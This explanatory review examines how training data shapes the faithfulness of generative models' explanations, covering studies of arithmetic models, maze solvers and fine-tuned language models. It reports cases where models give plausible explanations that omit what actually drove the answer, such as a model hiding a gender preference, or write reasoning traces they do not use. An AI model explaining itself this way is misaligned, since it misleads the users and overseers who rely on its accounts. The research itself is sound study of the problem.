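# How training data quality and composition affect explanations from generative models

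## What makes an explanation meaningful, and where training data comes in

A generative model, such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, is a computer program that learns from a large collection of existing material and then produces new text, images, audio or video. People who want to know why a model produced a particular output commonly turn to two kinds of explanation. One is the model's own account of its answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. The other identifies the training data behind the output, such as the articles, pictures or worked examples the model learned from. The quality and composition of the training data affect both.

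Generated outputs are hard to explain partly because each one contains so much information. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024), an early survey of the subject, contrasts them with the outputs of older systems that only sort things into classes. A yes-or-no classifier produces one bit to explain, while a generated image can contain millions of bits, and a reader may ask about any part of it, or about its tone or style.

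### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in up to three stages, each with a different kind of data. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Schneider describes a typical mixture as computer code, Wikipedia articles and bulk copies of the web. Image generators that take written requests need pairs of pictures and captions. Many of them are diffusion models, which learn by removing noise that developers have added to pictures.

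Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. Each example usually contains an instruction, some input and the desired output. That output may include a rationale (a written explanation attached to the answer) or a reasoning trace (the steps written before the answer), so developers can show the model directly what an explanation should look like. They can also use fine-tuning to add specialist knowledge, for example of medicine.

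The last stage of training uses preferences and rewards. People rank several of the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those rankings and then adjust the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly. For mathematics, developers can instead reward any reasoning trace that ends in the correct answer, without human judges. Neither signal measures whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer, since the rankings reflect what people like and the correctness reward depends only on the answer.

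### Readable, plausible, faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for repeatedly confusing three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is readable if a person can follow it, plausible if a person finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output.

An invented case shows how an explanation can have some of these qualities without the others. Suppose a hospital group fine-tunes a chatbot on its old referral letters so that it can suggest diagnoses. Most letters on the cancer centre's letterhead concern patients who turned out to have lymphoma, so the model learns to suggest lymphoma whenever a letter has that letterhead. When a doctor asks why it suggested lymphoma, the chatbot replies that the patient has night sweats, weight loss and a swollen node in the neck. The reply is readable,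 and most doctors would accept it. But it is unfaithful, because the suggestion changes to an infection when the same letter is put on a dermatology clinic's letterhead. An explanation that named the letterhead would have been readable and faithful, but no doctor would have found it a convincing reason for the diagnosis. A full printout of the numbers inside the model would be complete but unreadable.

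*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a model predicts epilepsy from the weekday of the appointment but cites blood counts as its reason. The paper also gives a case where faithfulness is of little use. A student asks for the value of 5!, and the model has simply memorised 120. A faithful explanation would teach the student nothing, whereas 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 would show how to get the answer. What makes an explanation meaningful therefore depends on who needs it. A plausible explanation is enough for the student, but the doctor, who has to decide whether to rely on the model's suggestion, needs one that she can follow and that is also true of the model.

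The same failure occurs in real models. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations mentioned skills, character and age. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. No explanation in either version mentioned gender.

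Matton and colleagues also took thirty questions from medical licensing exams, removed facts from them one at a time, and compared the effect on the answers with how often the explanations mentioned each fact. One question concerned a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Removing her mental state on arrival changed the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than removing any other fact, yet its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which affected the answers far less. The results show a gap between the facts that influence answers and the facts that explanations mention, but the sample is small and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so they give little idea of how large the gap is in current models.

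Readability doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation either, because a reader can follow every sentence of a reasoning trace without knowing which ones affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a trace contributes. They cut the trace off at a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike because both raise the possibility of a mistake. The first, a general suspicion about the problem setup, had no effect. The second, a suspicion about the coordinates of one point, exposed a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged the steps from the text alone did somewhat better than a simple baseline, but even the more capable ones fell well short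 of the performance the measurements would have allowed.

The three qualities do not necessarily conflict. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), plausibility scores rose together with faithfulness scores on two datasets. The authors warn that their sample was small, and plausibility was scored by another language model, GPT-4o, rather than by people. Larger models also wrote better explanations overall, which could explain much of the link. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. Training a model for faithful reasoning alone raised the readability of its traces by 1.5 points on average, while training it for correct answers alone lowered readability by 2.1 points. These changes are small on a scale where all the scores were above 90, but they suggest that the choice of reward can raise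 or lower readability.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than readability or plausibility. Readability has fairly direct measures. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses length, repetition, backtracking, and whether a weaker model can complete a half-finished trace. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people. But nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer and compare it with the explanation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, for example by altering the input or the explanation and seeing what happens to the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that the results of such tests can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation approximates the model's real process and so loses something. They would ask whether an explanation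 is faithful enough for a given use instead of whether it is faithful or not.

Agarwal and colleagues think that ordinary training pushes models towards plausibility. Pretraining rewards text that resembles what people write, and people write convincing explanations. Human rankings then favour whatever sounds coherent to the ranker. This argument attributes the problem to the data, but it is based on how training works and has no experimental support.

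### Quality and composition

Training data quality is the degree to which the examples are correct, consistent, well annotated and free of needless duplication. In the hospital's files, a letter might contain the wrong blood count, or a rationale might support a diagnosis of infection while the answer beside it is lymphoma. An annotator might attach a note to the wrong patient, or a software fault might save one letter forty times.

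Training data composition means the kinds of examples in the data and their proportions. Here it includes how many letters come from the cancer centre and how many from general practices, whether the collection also contains textbooks, and how often a rare disease appears compared with common ones.

Quality and composition can change independently. The hospital could change only the quality by keeping the same letters and moving the misplaced notes back to the right patients. To change only the composition, it could replace some of the cancer centre's lymphoma letters with equally careful ones about patients the centre sent home healthy, and add lymphoma letters from general practices. Only the change in composition would address the letterhead problem. Even if every original letter had been flawless, the model would still have learned the shortcut, because letterhead and diagnosis went together.

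Training a model on better human-written rationales could make its explanations more convincing without making them more faithful. A doctor's rationale, if honest, reports how the doctor reasoned. A model that learns to imitate it learns to cite symptoms, whether or not the symptoms determine its own answer.

Changing the quality of a dataset often changes its composition too. If a dataset contains forty copies of one letter, deleting thirty-nine of them improves its quality but also alters its proportions. A filter that removes badly written web pages will probably remove more forum posts than encyclopaedia articles. An experimenter who cleans a dataset has therefore often changed both quality and composition, and may not be able to tell which change mattered.

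Schneider's survey shows how little researchers had established by 2024 about how training data affects explanations. It cites evidence that including computer code in the training data improves some kinds of reasoning, but says only that composition is likely to affect explanations too. On quality, it offers a thought experiment in which a model trained on correct results paired with erroneous explanations might do its tasks well but explain them badly. In the extreme case, a model would never produce words such as "because" if they never appeared in its training text.

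### The two roles of data

Training data shapes the explanations a model writes, but it can also be the explanation. Suppose the hospital had a tool that retrieved the training letters behind the lymphoma suggestion. The doctor might find that the letters had little in common except the letterhead, which the chatbot's own explanation had left out.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations also applies to explanations that cite training data. A faithful one names examples that affected the output. The usual measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in the model's behaviour when developers remove one example and retrain. Resemblance between an output and a training example is weaker evidence of influence. *Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that turns each generated image and each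 training image into short statements about objects, attributes and style, then looks for matching statements. The results are easy to read, but a red car in both a training image and a generated image does not establish that one led to the other.

Huang, Weng and Yang (2025), in *PXGen*, rely still less on the training data. They explain an image model through a handful of representative pictures, which the user may supply from anywhere, because they consider it unrealistic to trace all the training items behind a commercial model. In their demonstration, they trained the model on 4,000 handwritten zeros and probed it with about 56,000 other images of digits. This shows what the model can reproduce but reveals much less about which training data that ability came from.

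Both roles depend on access to the training data. Schneider points out that commercial developers do not share this data and often do not publish even a rough summary, so outsiders cannot check which explanations a model learned from or show which examples contributed to an output.

The surveys cover the two roles separately. Schneider lists four sources of explainability: the model's design, the training objective, the prompt and the training data. Schneider's scheme places methods for measuring the influence of single training examples elsewhere, among the techniques. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review in the journal *AI*, sorts the field by what an explanation is about, which may be a feature of the output, the behaviour of the model's internal representations, or the data and knowledge sources behind the output. The last group includes both training data and documents that a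 system looks up while answering, although only training data helps form the model.

The review covers 63 articles found through an April 2025 search of six databases, of which 18 are reviews and 45 are empirical studies. It excludes preprints, which by its own account make up a substantial share of new work, so it is somewhat behind current research. It proposes judging explanations by how far they reveal the mechanism, how well users understand them, and how accurately they reflect what the model does. The last two criteria correspond roughly to readable and faithful. Plausibility is not a separate criterion, which is a pity because it is the quality most easily mistaken for the others. Many of the studies reviewed evaluated the model's performance rather than the explanation, a fair number evaluated nothing, and few surveyed users.

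### What each kind of evidence can show

The cleanest way to show that data changes explanations is to train models that differ only in their data, repeat the runs to account for chance, and compare what the models write. Any consistent difference then comes from the data, at least for models of that size. Studying released models shows what explanations people actually receive, but it cannot isolate the effect of data because the models also differ in size, design and tuning. Inspecting a model's internals can reveal what drives an answer, but it reveals little about where that came from unless the researcher also varies the data. Removing data and retraining the model tests the data's effect directly but takes a great deal of computation. Influence estimates take less computation but need checking against such removals. Searching an open training collection can show that a passage was there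 for the model to learn from, but not that it affected the model's explanations.

User studies measure whether people understand an explanation and make better decisions with it, but not whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the odd ones, so their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

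## Small models trained on noisy reasoning steps

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on computer-generated examples know everything in its training data and can corrupt as much of it as they like. The tasks have to be simple, but every step has a right answer, so a program can check the reasoning as well as the result.

It isn't obvious why writing out steps should improve a model's answers at all. *Why think step by step?* (2023) traces the benefit to a property of training data called locality: each document covers a small neighbourhood of related facts, and the neighbourhoods overlap. Plenty of text mentions France together with Paris, and plenty mentions Paris together with its oceanic climate. Much less text links the country directly to the climate of its capital. A model might manage a direct answer about the climate of France's capital, but it has a better chance if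 it first writes that the capital is Paris. In symbols, it replaces one relationship that it has rarely seen with two that it has often seen:

P(climate | country) = Σ P(climate | capital) × P(capital | country)

The sum runs over the possible capitals, and the formula holds as long as the country affects the answer only through its capital. If most training documents stated the country and the climate together, writing "Paris" as an intermediate step would help little. So the composition of the training data determines whether a written step is useful. Even when the step is useful, a model may write "Paris" and still reach its answer without using it.

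### Arithmetic with corrupted steps

Zhong (2026) describes an experiment, carried out with a group of students, on whether a model uses the step it writes. Each training example is a short chain made of a prompt, one reasoning step and a solution, for instance:

23 × 49 − 15 → 60 − 15 → 45

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. For example, 23 times 49 is 1,127, and subtracting 97 eleven times leaves 60. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but it had only three layers. It trained on 2,000,000 chains.

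The researchers generated each chain correctly and then added noise. They replaced numbers in the prompt with random ones at a rate ε1 and numbers in the reasoning step at a rate ε2, but did not change the solution. A chain with a corrupted step might read 23 × 49 − 15 → 71 − 8 → 45. Changing the two rates varies the quality of the data without changing its composition.

They tested faithfulness in two ways. The consistency test compares the step a model writes with the answer it then gives. One of its measures, RIR1 (from "reasoning inconsistency ratio"), is the share of chains with a wrong step that still end in the right answer. If the model writes 71 − 15 and then answers 45, it cannot have got 45 from what it wrote. A high RIR1 therefore suggests unfaithful reasoning.

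In the intervention test, the researchers overwrite the step and see whether the answer changes. If they change 60 − 15 to 70 − 15, a model that works from the step will answer 55, while a model that works from the prompt will still answer 45. The interventional non-flip rate, or INR, is the share of trials in which the model's preferred answer stays the same.

Intervention is a stronger test than checking whether chains are consistent, because the prompt and the step always agree in clean data. A model could get every answer right from either one, and its chains would look consistent in both cases. But INR has a weakness too, since an altered step might change the model's answer by making it uncertain, even if the model didn't carry out the step. The researchers therefore also compared the model's probabilities for all 97 possible answers with those each way of reasoning would produce.

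On clean data, INR was zero. The model used its written step even though it could have scored just as well by ignoring it. At each level of prompt noise, models kept using the step while step noise was low, but unfaithfulness rose sharply on both kinds of measure once step noise passed a critical level. The pattern was the same for arithmetic modulo 83.

### Why the model stops using its own step

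How much the model relied on its written steps also depended on the length of training. In a run of 62,500 updates with 1% of prompts and 10% of steps corrupted (ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.1), the model learned the format of the chains within the first thousand updates. Next it worked from the written step and got about 90% of its answers right. It then used both the prompt and the step, answering confidently when they agreed and spreading its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they disagreed. Finally it worked from the prompt alone, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. It still wrote a readable step before every answer, so someone who saw only the finished model would have no reason to suspect that it ignored those steps.

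The noise rates are enough to explain this. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration worked out from those rates, not a result of the experiment. Out of 10,000 training chains, about 8,910 are clean, 990 have only a corrupted step, 90 have only a corrupted prompt, and 10 have both. When the prompt and the step disagree, and only one of them is corrupt, the odds that it is the step are

ε2(1 − ε1) : ε1(1 − ε2) = 0.1 × 0.99 : 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099 : 0.009 = 11 : 1

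A model that always follows the step is right on the clean chains and the 90 with a corrupted prompt, for an accuracy of 90%. A model that always follows the prompt is right on the clean chains and the 990 with a corrupted step, for an accuracy of 99%. The researchers measured 90% before the switch and 99% after it. Training rewards the model only for predicting the solution, not for using what it has just written, so with enough training it stops using the less reliable source.

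The same kind of calculation explains why the model enters the mixed phase even though its accuracy does not improve there. Training penalises the model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake incurs a large penalty. If the model hedges as well as each rule allows, the average penalty on the solution is about 0.78 for following the step, 0.50 for answering only when the two sources agree, and 0.10 for following the prompt. Moving from following the step to the mixed phase therefore lowers the average penalty. In the experiment, most of the steep falls in the penalty coincided with a change of phase.

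Results at other noise rates were consistent with the odds. When the researchers swapped the two rates, making the prompt the less reliable source, the model kept using the step to the end. When both rates were 10%, the odds were even and the model stayed in the mixed phase. Its predictions were still some way from the best possible, so the researchers suspect it had got stuck there.

Zhong reports that faithful reasoning survives when ε2 is slightly larger than ε1, even though relying on the prompt instead of the written step would then be more accurate. This is because the rule that uses the written step is easier to learn. Getting 45 from 60 − 15 takes one operation, while getting it from 23 × 49 − 15 takes two. Networks trained in the usual way tend to settle on the simpler rule, and a small gain in accuracy may not be enough to make them switch. For example, if 10% of prompts and 12%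 of steps were corrupt, switching to the prompt would raise accuracy only from 88% to 90%.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers made the prompt harder by using expressions of the form (a + b) × c − d, and models kept using the written step at higher noise levels. They also changed the modulus to 29, so the harder prompt was not the only difference. In the other, they kept the training data free of errors but reversed the order, so that the easy expression came first and the hard one became the written step. The model still answered from the easy expression, ignoring the written step. Clean data was therefore not enough to make the reasoning faithful, because the written step also had to be the easiest way to get the answer.

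The researchers also tested prompts with a shortcut, but this result is harder to interpret. They used expressions such as (a − b) × c, where certain values of c, most obviously 0, make the answer easy to guess without the intermediate step. They report a lower INR on these problems and take this as a sign that the model skipped the step, but by their own definition a lower INR means that it relied on the step more. "Lower" is probably a slip, since the caption of the accompanying graph describes a high INR and their other measures also suggest skipping. The zeros cause a more serious problem. If a model wrongly writes 7 × 0 and then answers 0, RIR1 counts the chain as unfaithful because a right answer followed a wrong step, even though the model may have done exactly what the step required.

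Chance also matters more than the term "critical threshold" suggests. When the researchers trained models on three datasets that differed only in their random draws, the phases began at different times and the models did not all finish in the same phase. A larger, five-layer model moved quickly through the early phases and was no longer using its written step within 10,000 updates, although the slower progression returned when the researchers switched to a harder task, modulo 113. A noise level that leaves one model faithful may therefore be too high for a larger model, or for the same model after longer training.

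### Mazes with swapped traces

The arithmetic models learned to ignore steps that were wrong a tenth of the time. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models only on incorrect reasoning traces.

The models had to find a path between two squares of a 30 × 30 maze. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of squares to explore and another of squares it has finished with. At each step it picks the square to explore with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Each line of the trace records a square added to one of the lists, with its coordinates and its g and h values. Because the rules are fixed, a program can replay a model's trace and reject it at the first illegal move, such as exploring a wall.

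The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 500,000 mazes each. One group trained only on mazes and correct paths. A second group also trained on the A* trace for each maze. A third trained on the same mazes, paths and traces, but with the traces shuffled so that each maze was paired with the record of a search through a different maze. The researchers ran this comparison on "Wilson" mazes, which have no loops, and on grids with randomly scattered walls. They also tested every model on cave-like grids, which were in neither training set.

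| Training mazes | Traces in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid traces among those | Correct paths, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0.0% | 95.4% |

Adding traces to the Wilson data greatly raised accuracy. On Wilson mazes, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones, and the small difference could easily be chance. On random walls, swapped traces did much better, and they still did when the researchers retrained both models from a different random starting point (87% accuracy with swapped traces, 65% with correct ones).

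The models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid trace. Their traces had the form of an A* search, but typically began at a square other than the maze's start or ran into a wall. Anyone who read such a trace as an account of how the model found the path would be misled.

The quality of the training traces affected what the models wrote, since the share of valid traces in their output fell from 97.7% to zero. But accuracy did not fall, so a developer who judged the training data by the resulting model's accuracy would have rated the swapped traces as equal to the correct ones, or better.

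Even models trained on correct traces did not always explain their answers accurately. In about 8% of its answers across all the test mazes, the Wilson model wrote a search that followed A*'s rules but then gave a different path from the one the search had found. Traces were also less likely to be valid on harder problems. In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes). On new mazes in that range, 88% of the model's correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found a correct path in only 16% of cases, and 52% of those paths came with a valid trace.

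Trace length can also mislead people, who tend to assume that a longer trace means a harder problem. On Wilson mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces closely followed the amount of searching A* needed (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on grids with random walls there was almost no correlation (0.02). Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the model 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal. It solved five, and on many of the others it kept writing until it reached its length limit. This is an effect of training data composition, because the model had trained on only one kind of maze.

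Mixing correct and swapped traces in one dataset produced worse results than using either kind alone. In a smaller set of experiments, with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the traces, then recovered as they approached a full swap. They conclude that consistency matters more for accuracy than correctness does. A half-swapped dataset contains more correct traces than a fully swapped one, whose errors are uniform, but it gives the model two incompatible patterns to learn.

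### How the two studies fit together

In both studies, the training data contained enough information to find the answer without the trace. The arithmetic prompt gave the solution in 99% of chains, and the maze always determined which paths were legal. Once the trace became less reliable than the problem, the models could keep or improve their accuracy while their traces lost their connection with the answer.

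If the swapped traces gave the models no information about the maze, it is unclear why accuracy rose from 10% to 83%. Locality can't be the reason, because each training example already showed the maze and its path together, and the swapped trace supplied no missing link between them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, speculate that a trace acts as an addition to the prompt, which makes a good answer more likely whether or not a person can understand the trace. Another possibility is that writing a long trace gives the model more computation before it answers. Neither the maze study nor the arithmetic study settles which explanation is right.

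Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should stop treating traces as explanations and check the answers instead. They claim only that a trace's meaning may be an accident of the training data, not that a trace can never be meaningful. The swapped traces are good evidence for that narrower claim but weaker evidence that traces in general are uninformative, since the models trained on correct traces usually wrote valid ones on familiar mazes.

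The maze study also measures whether traces are valid, which is slightly different from whether they are faithful. A trace is valid if it follows the rules of A* for the maze in question. A model could write a valid trace and ignore it, or write an invalid one that still affected its answer. To test whether the traces affected the answers, the researchers would have had to alter them while the model was solving a maze, as Zhong's group did with the arithmetic steps. The swapped models' traces are still clearly unfaithful, because a search through a different maze can't be a correct report of how the model solved this one.

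### How far the results reach

Zhong suggests that clean reasoning traces may turn a model that matches patterns into one that reasons from its own steps, but has tested this only on the arithmetic task. That task has one reasoning step, which a three-layer network can learn to skip. Skipping would presumably be much harder in a problem with twenty steps, where computing the answer directly from the question is far more complicated. The result with the harder prompt also suggests this, so the thresholds in the arithmetic study may be pessimistic for long problems.

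The noise is also artificial. Real mistakes in reasoning traces usually follow patterns, such as forgetting to carry a digit or misreading a question, and a model can learn these patterns as rules. Corrupted arithmetic steps have no pattern to learn, but swapped maze traces have a consistent form, which may partly explain why the models performed so well despite the swaps.

The arithmetic study also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for correct answers. Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to their maze models, using a common method called GRPO. It raised accuracy in every case on the kind of maze the model had trained on, but its effect on the traces varied. In the random-wall model trained on correct traces, correct paths rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of them with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. In the Wilson model, validity stayed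 at 97% to 98%. In models trained on partly swapped traces, validity rose from 85% to 92% with a quarter of the traces swapped, but fell from 81% to 74% with half swapped and from 30% to 13% with three quarters swapped. Validity held steady or rose where it began at 85% or above and fell where it began lower. Five runs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the effect of rewards on a model's reasoning depends partly on its earlier training data.

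Unlike these small models, large language models may also have learned how to do the task during pretraining. Valmeekam and colleagues got partly similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained model on swapped traces, though its earlier training makes the cause harder to isolate. Researchers have caught released models giving unfaithful reasoning, but there is also evidence of faithful reasoning. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) found that language models given controlled arithmetic problems computed the answer piece by piece as they wrote, and had not already worked it out when they finished reading the question.

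## Fine-tuning language models on written explanations

Unlike the maze and arithmetic researchers, most developers start from a pretrained model, and they can teach it to explain its answers by putting explanations into the fine-tuning data. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, proposed an early version of this. They suggested asking the people who would use a system to supply a reason with each training label. Each example then has an input x, a label y and an explanation e, and the model learns to predict the last two together:

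P(y, e | x) = P(y | x) × P(e | y, x)

Their models classified or scored inputs and did not write text. In one experiment, the training data was 2,000 photographs of skin lesions, each labeled with a diagnosis and one of 47 group numbers. A non-expert had grouped lesions that looked alike, and the group number served as the explanation.

Codella and colleagues acknowledged that this method copies the user's reasoning and does not examine the model's. They scored explanations as they scored labels, by comparing them with the ones a person had given, which tests plausibility. They expected users to trust the system more when its explanations matched their intuitions. That trust would be misplaced if the model reached its answers for other reasons.

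In the same year, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues released e-SNLI, which became a standard dataset of written explanations. It contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers justified each label in a sentence or so. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed such datasets in *Teach Me to Explain* and found that many e-SNLI explanations follow templates. A typical one restates both sentences and adds that the first doesn't imply the second. Annotators also leave out reasons that seem obvious to them, and different annotators justify the same label differently. The templates are the worst of these problems for studying faithfulness, because a model can fill one in once it has a label, regardless of how it arrived at that label.

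### Correct and incorrect traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked whether the reasoning traces in fine-tuning data need to be correct. Their experiment is similar to the one with swapped maze traces, but uses pretrained models. They chose questions that a program can split into two checkable steps. One question lists a man's jobs with their dates and asks who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The first step classifies how the two periods are related (here, one falls during the other). The second picks out the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. To make the incorrect traces, they substituted a wrong category and a wrong fact but kept the right answer.

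They fine-tuned two small models on three question sets: CoTemp QA (dated facts like these), MARCO (real Bing search queries), and bAbI (short comprehension puzzles). They then repeated the CoTemp experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters. The middle three columns of the table give the percentage of right answers after each kind of training, and the last two give the percentage of traces that named the right category.

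| Model and questions | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Right category, correct traces | Right category, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama 8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 | 20.0 |
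| Qwen 1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 | 17.8 |
| Llama 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 | 3.5 |

The quality of the training traces clearly affected what the models wrote. In every row, the model trained on correct traces named the right category at least twice as often. The effect on answer accuracy was less consistent. Incorrect traces beat correct ones by 11 points for Qwen on CoTemp, but correct traces won in four of the seven rows, and training on answers alone beat correct traces in five. Bhambri and colleagues say the 8B result confirms the smaller models' results, though incorrect traces lowered that model's accuracy by nearly three points. Their weaker conclusion, that incorrect traces don't always lower accuracy, is fairer.

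Their scores for the second step, picking out the fact, are probably less reliable than the category scores. After training on traces that cited a wrong fact every time, the small Llama model still scored 74% on this step on CoTemp, against 79% after correct traces. On MARCO, both models scored higher after incorrect traces. Facts about the same person share many words, so the scoring may have given credit for wrong facts with similar wording.

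Models gave many right answers after faulty traces, even when they had been trained on correct ones. On bAbI, one model trained on correct traces gave the right answer after a faulty trace on 71.5% of the test questions, and got both right on only 22.6%. A model trained on incorrect traces, when asked about the man at Haigazian University, classified the relation as "overlap" and wrote that it needed the fact that he had worked at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959. It then correctly answered with the museum, which it could not have inferred from that fact.

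The researchers also ran a statistical test, found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers, and concluded that the two are independent. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to find a link doesn't prove there is none, and the test covered only the models trained on incorrect traces, where a link was least likely. Unlike Zhong's group, the researchers did not edit the traces to see whether the answers changed, so it is unknown whether a model that wrote a correct trace and a correct answer used the trace.

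### Traces that help models and traces that people can follow

Bhambri and colleagues then compared four kinds of trace on the CoTemp questions. The first kind came from DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers, and included only traces that ended in the right answer. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, turned these traces into the second kind, summaries of under 100 words, and separately into the third, after-the-fact explanations. The fourth kind was the two-step trace built by the program.

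Every model except Qwen3-8B answered most accurately after fine-tuning on the long R1 traces. Fine-tuning on the two-step traces gave the worst results.

People's ratings put the traces in nearly the opposite order. The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through the recruitment site Prolific and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group saw one kind of trace for the same five questions and rated it from 1 to 5. People rated the two-step traces 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion, the summaries 4.53, the after-the-fact explanations 4.29 and the R1 traces 3.31. They rated the mental demand of reading the R1 traces at 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the two-step traces.

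The two-step traces are easy to follow partly because they leave out most of the work. For a question about one woman's employers, the R1 trace goes through nine other jobs and compares the dates of each with the period in question, while the two-step trace just gives the category and cites the two jobs that match. A longer trace shows the model more of the method to imitate but is also more for the reader to get through, so length alone might explain both results. Style and content varied along with length, and the study can't separate their effects, so it doesn't establish that a trace has to be hard to read to be good training data.

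Two of the rating questions, listed under faithfulness, asked whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it fitted the facts in the passage. Participants gave the two-step traces 4.72 and 4.84 on these questions. But they couldn't see how the model computed its answers, so their ratings can't show whether the traces were faithful.

### When rationales lower accuracy

It has become common to add rationales to fine-tuning data, on the assumption that they help or at worst do nothing. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 18 datasets, from school mathematics to judging whether a product review is positive. For each dataset, they had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 training questions and kept only the rationales that led to the right answer. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an openly available model, once with the rationales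 and once with the answers alone.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. On QQP, where the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, they lowered accuracy by about nine points.

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. They then sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin B by its share of the N predictions:

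ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Fine-tuning with rationales improved expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks that gained most, average ECE was 0.506 after fine-tuning on answers alone and 0.059 after fine-tuning with rationales, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on answers alone had made the model badly overconfident, and rationales mostly prevented this. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on answers can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more certain of answers it already gets right, and that having to predict a long rationale as well interferes with this.

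Accuracy and calibration moved together across the tasks, with a correlation of 0.97:

improvement in ECE = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.05

By this formula, calibration should still improve if rationales lower accuracy by less than about six points, so accuracy could fall on most tasks while calibration improved on most. Some of the link between accuracy and calibration is arithmetic, though. If a model gives the same answer all ten times to nearly every question, its calibration error roughly equals its error rate, so answering more questions correctly improves both.

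Harder tasks gained more from rationales. The researchers had no direct measure of difficulty, so they tried several stand-ins. One was the average length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 wrote before any fine-tuning, and it predicted the effect fairly well:

change in accuracy = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

The result becomes positive at a length of about 192. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales showed no clear relationship, perhaps because that model had already been trained on similar questions.

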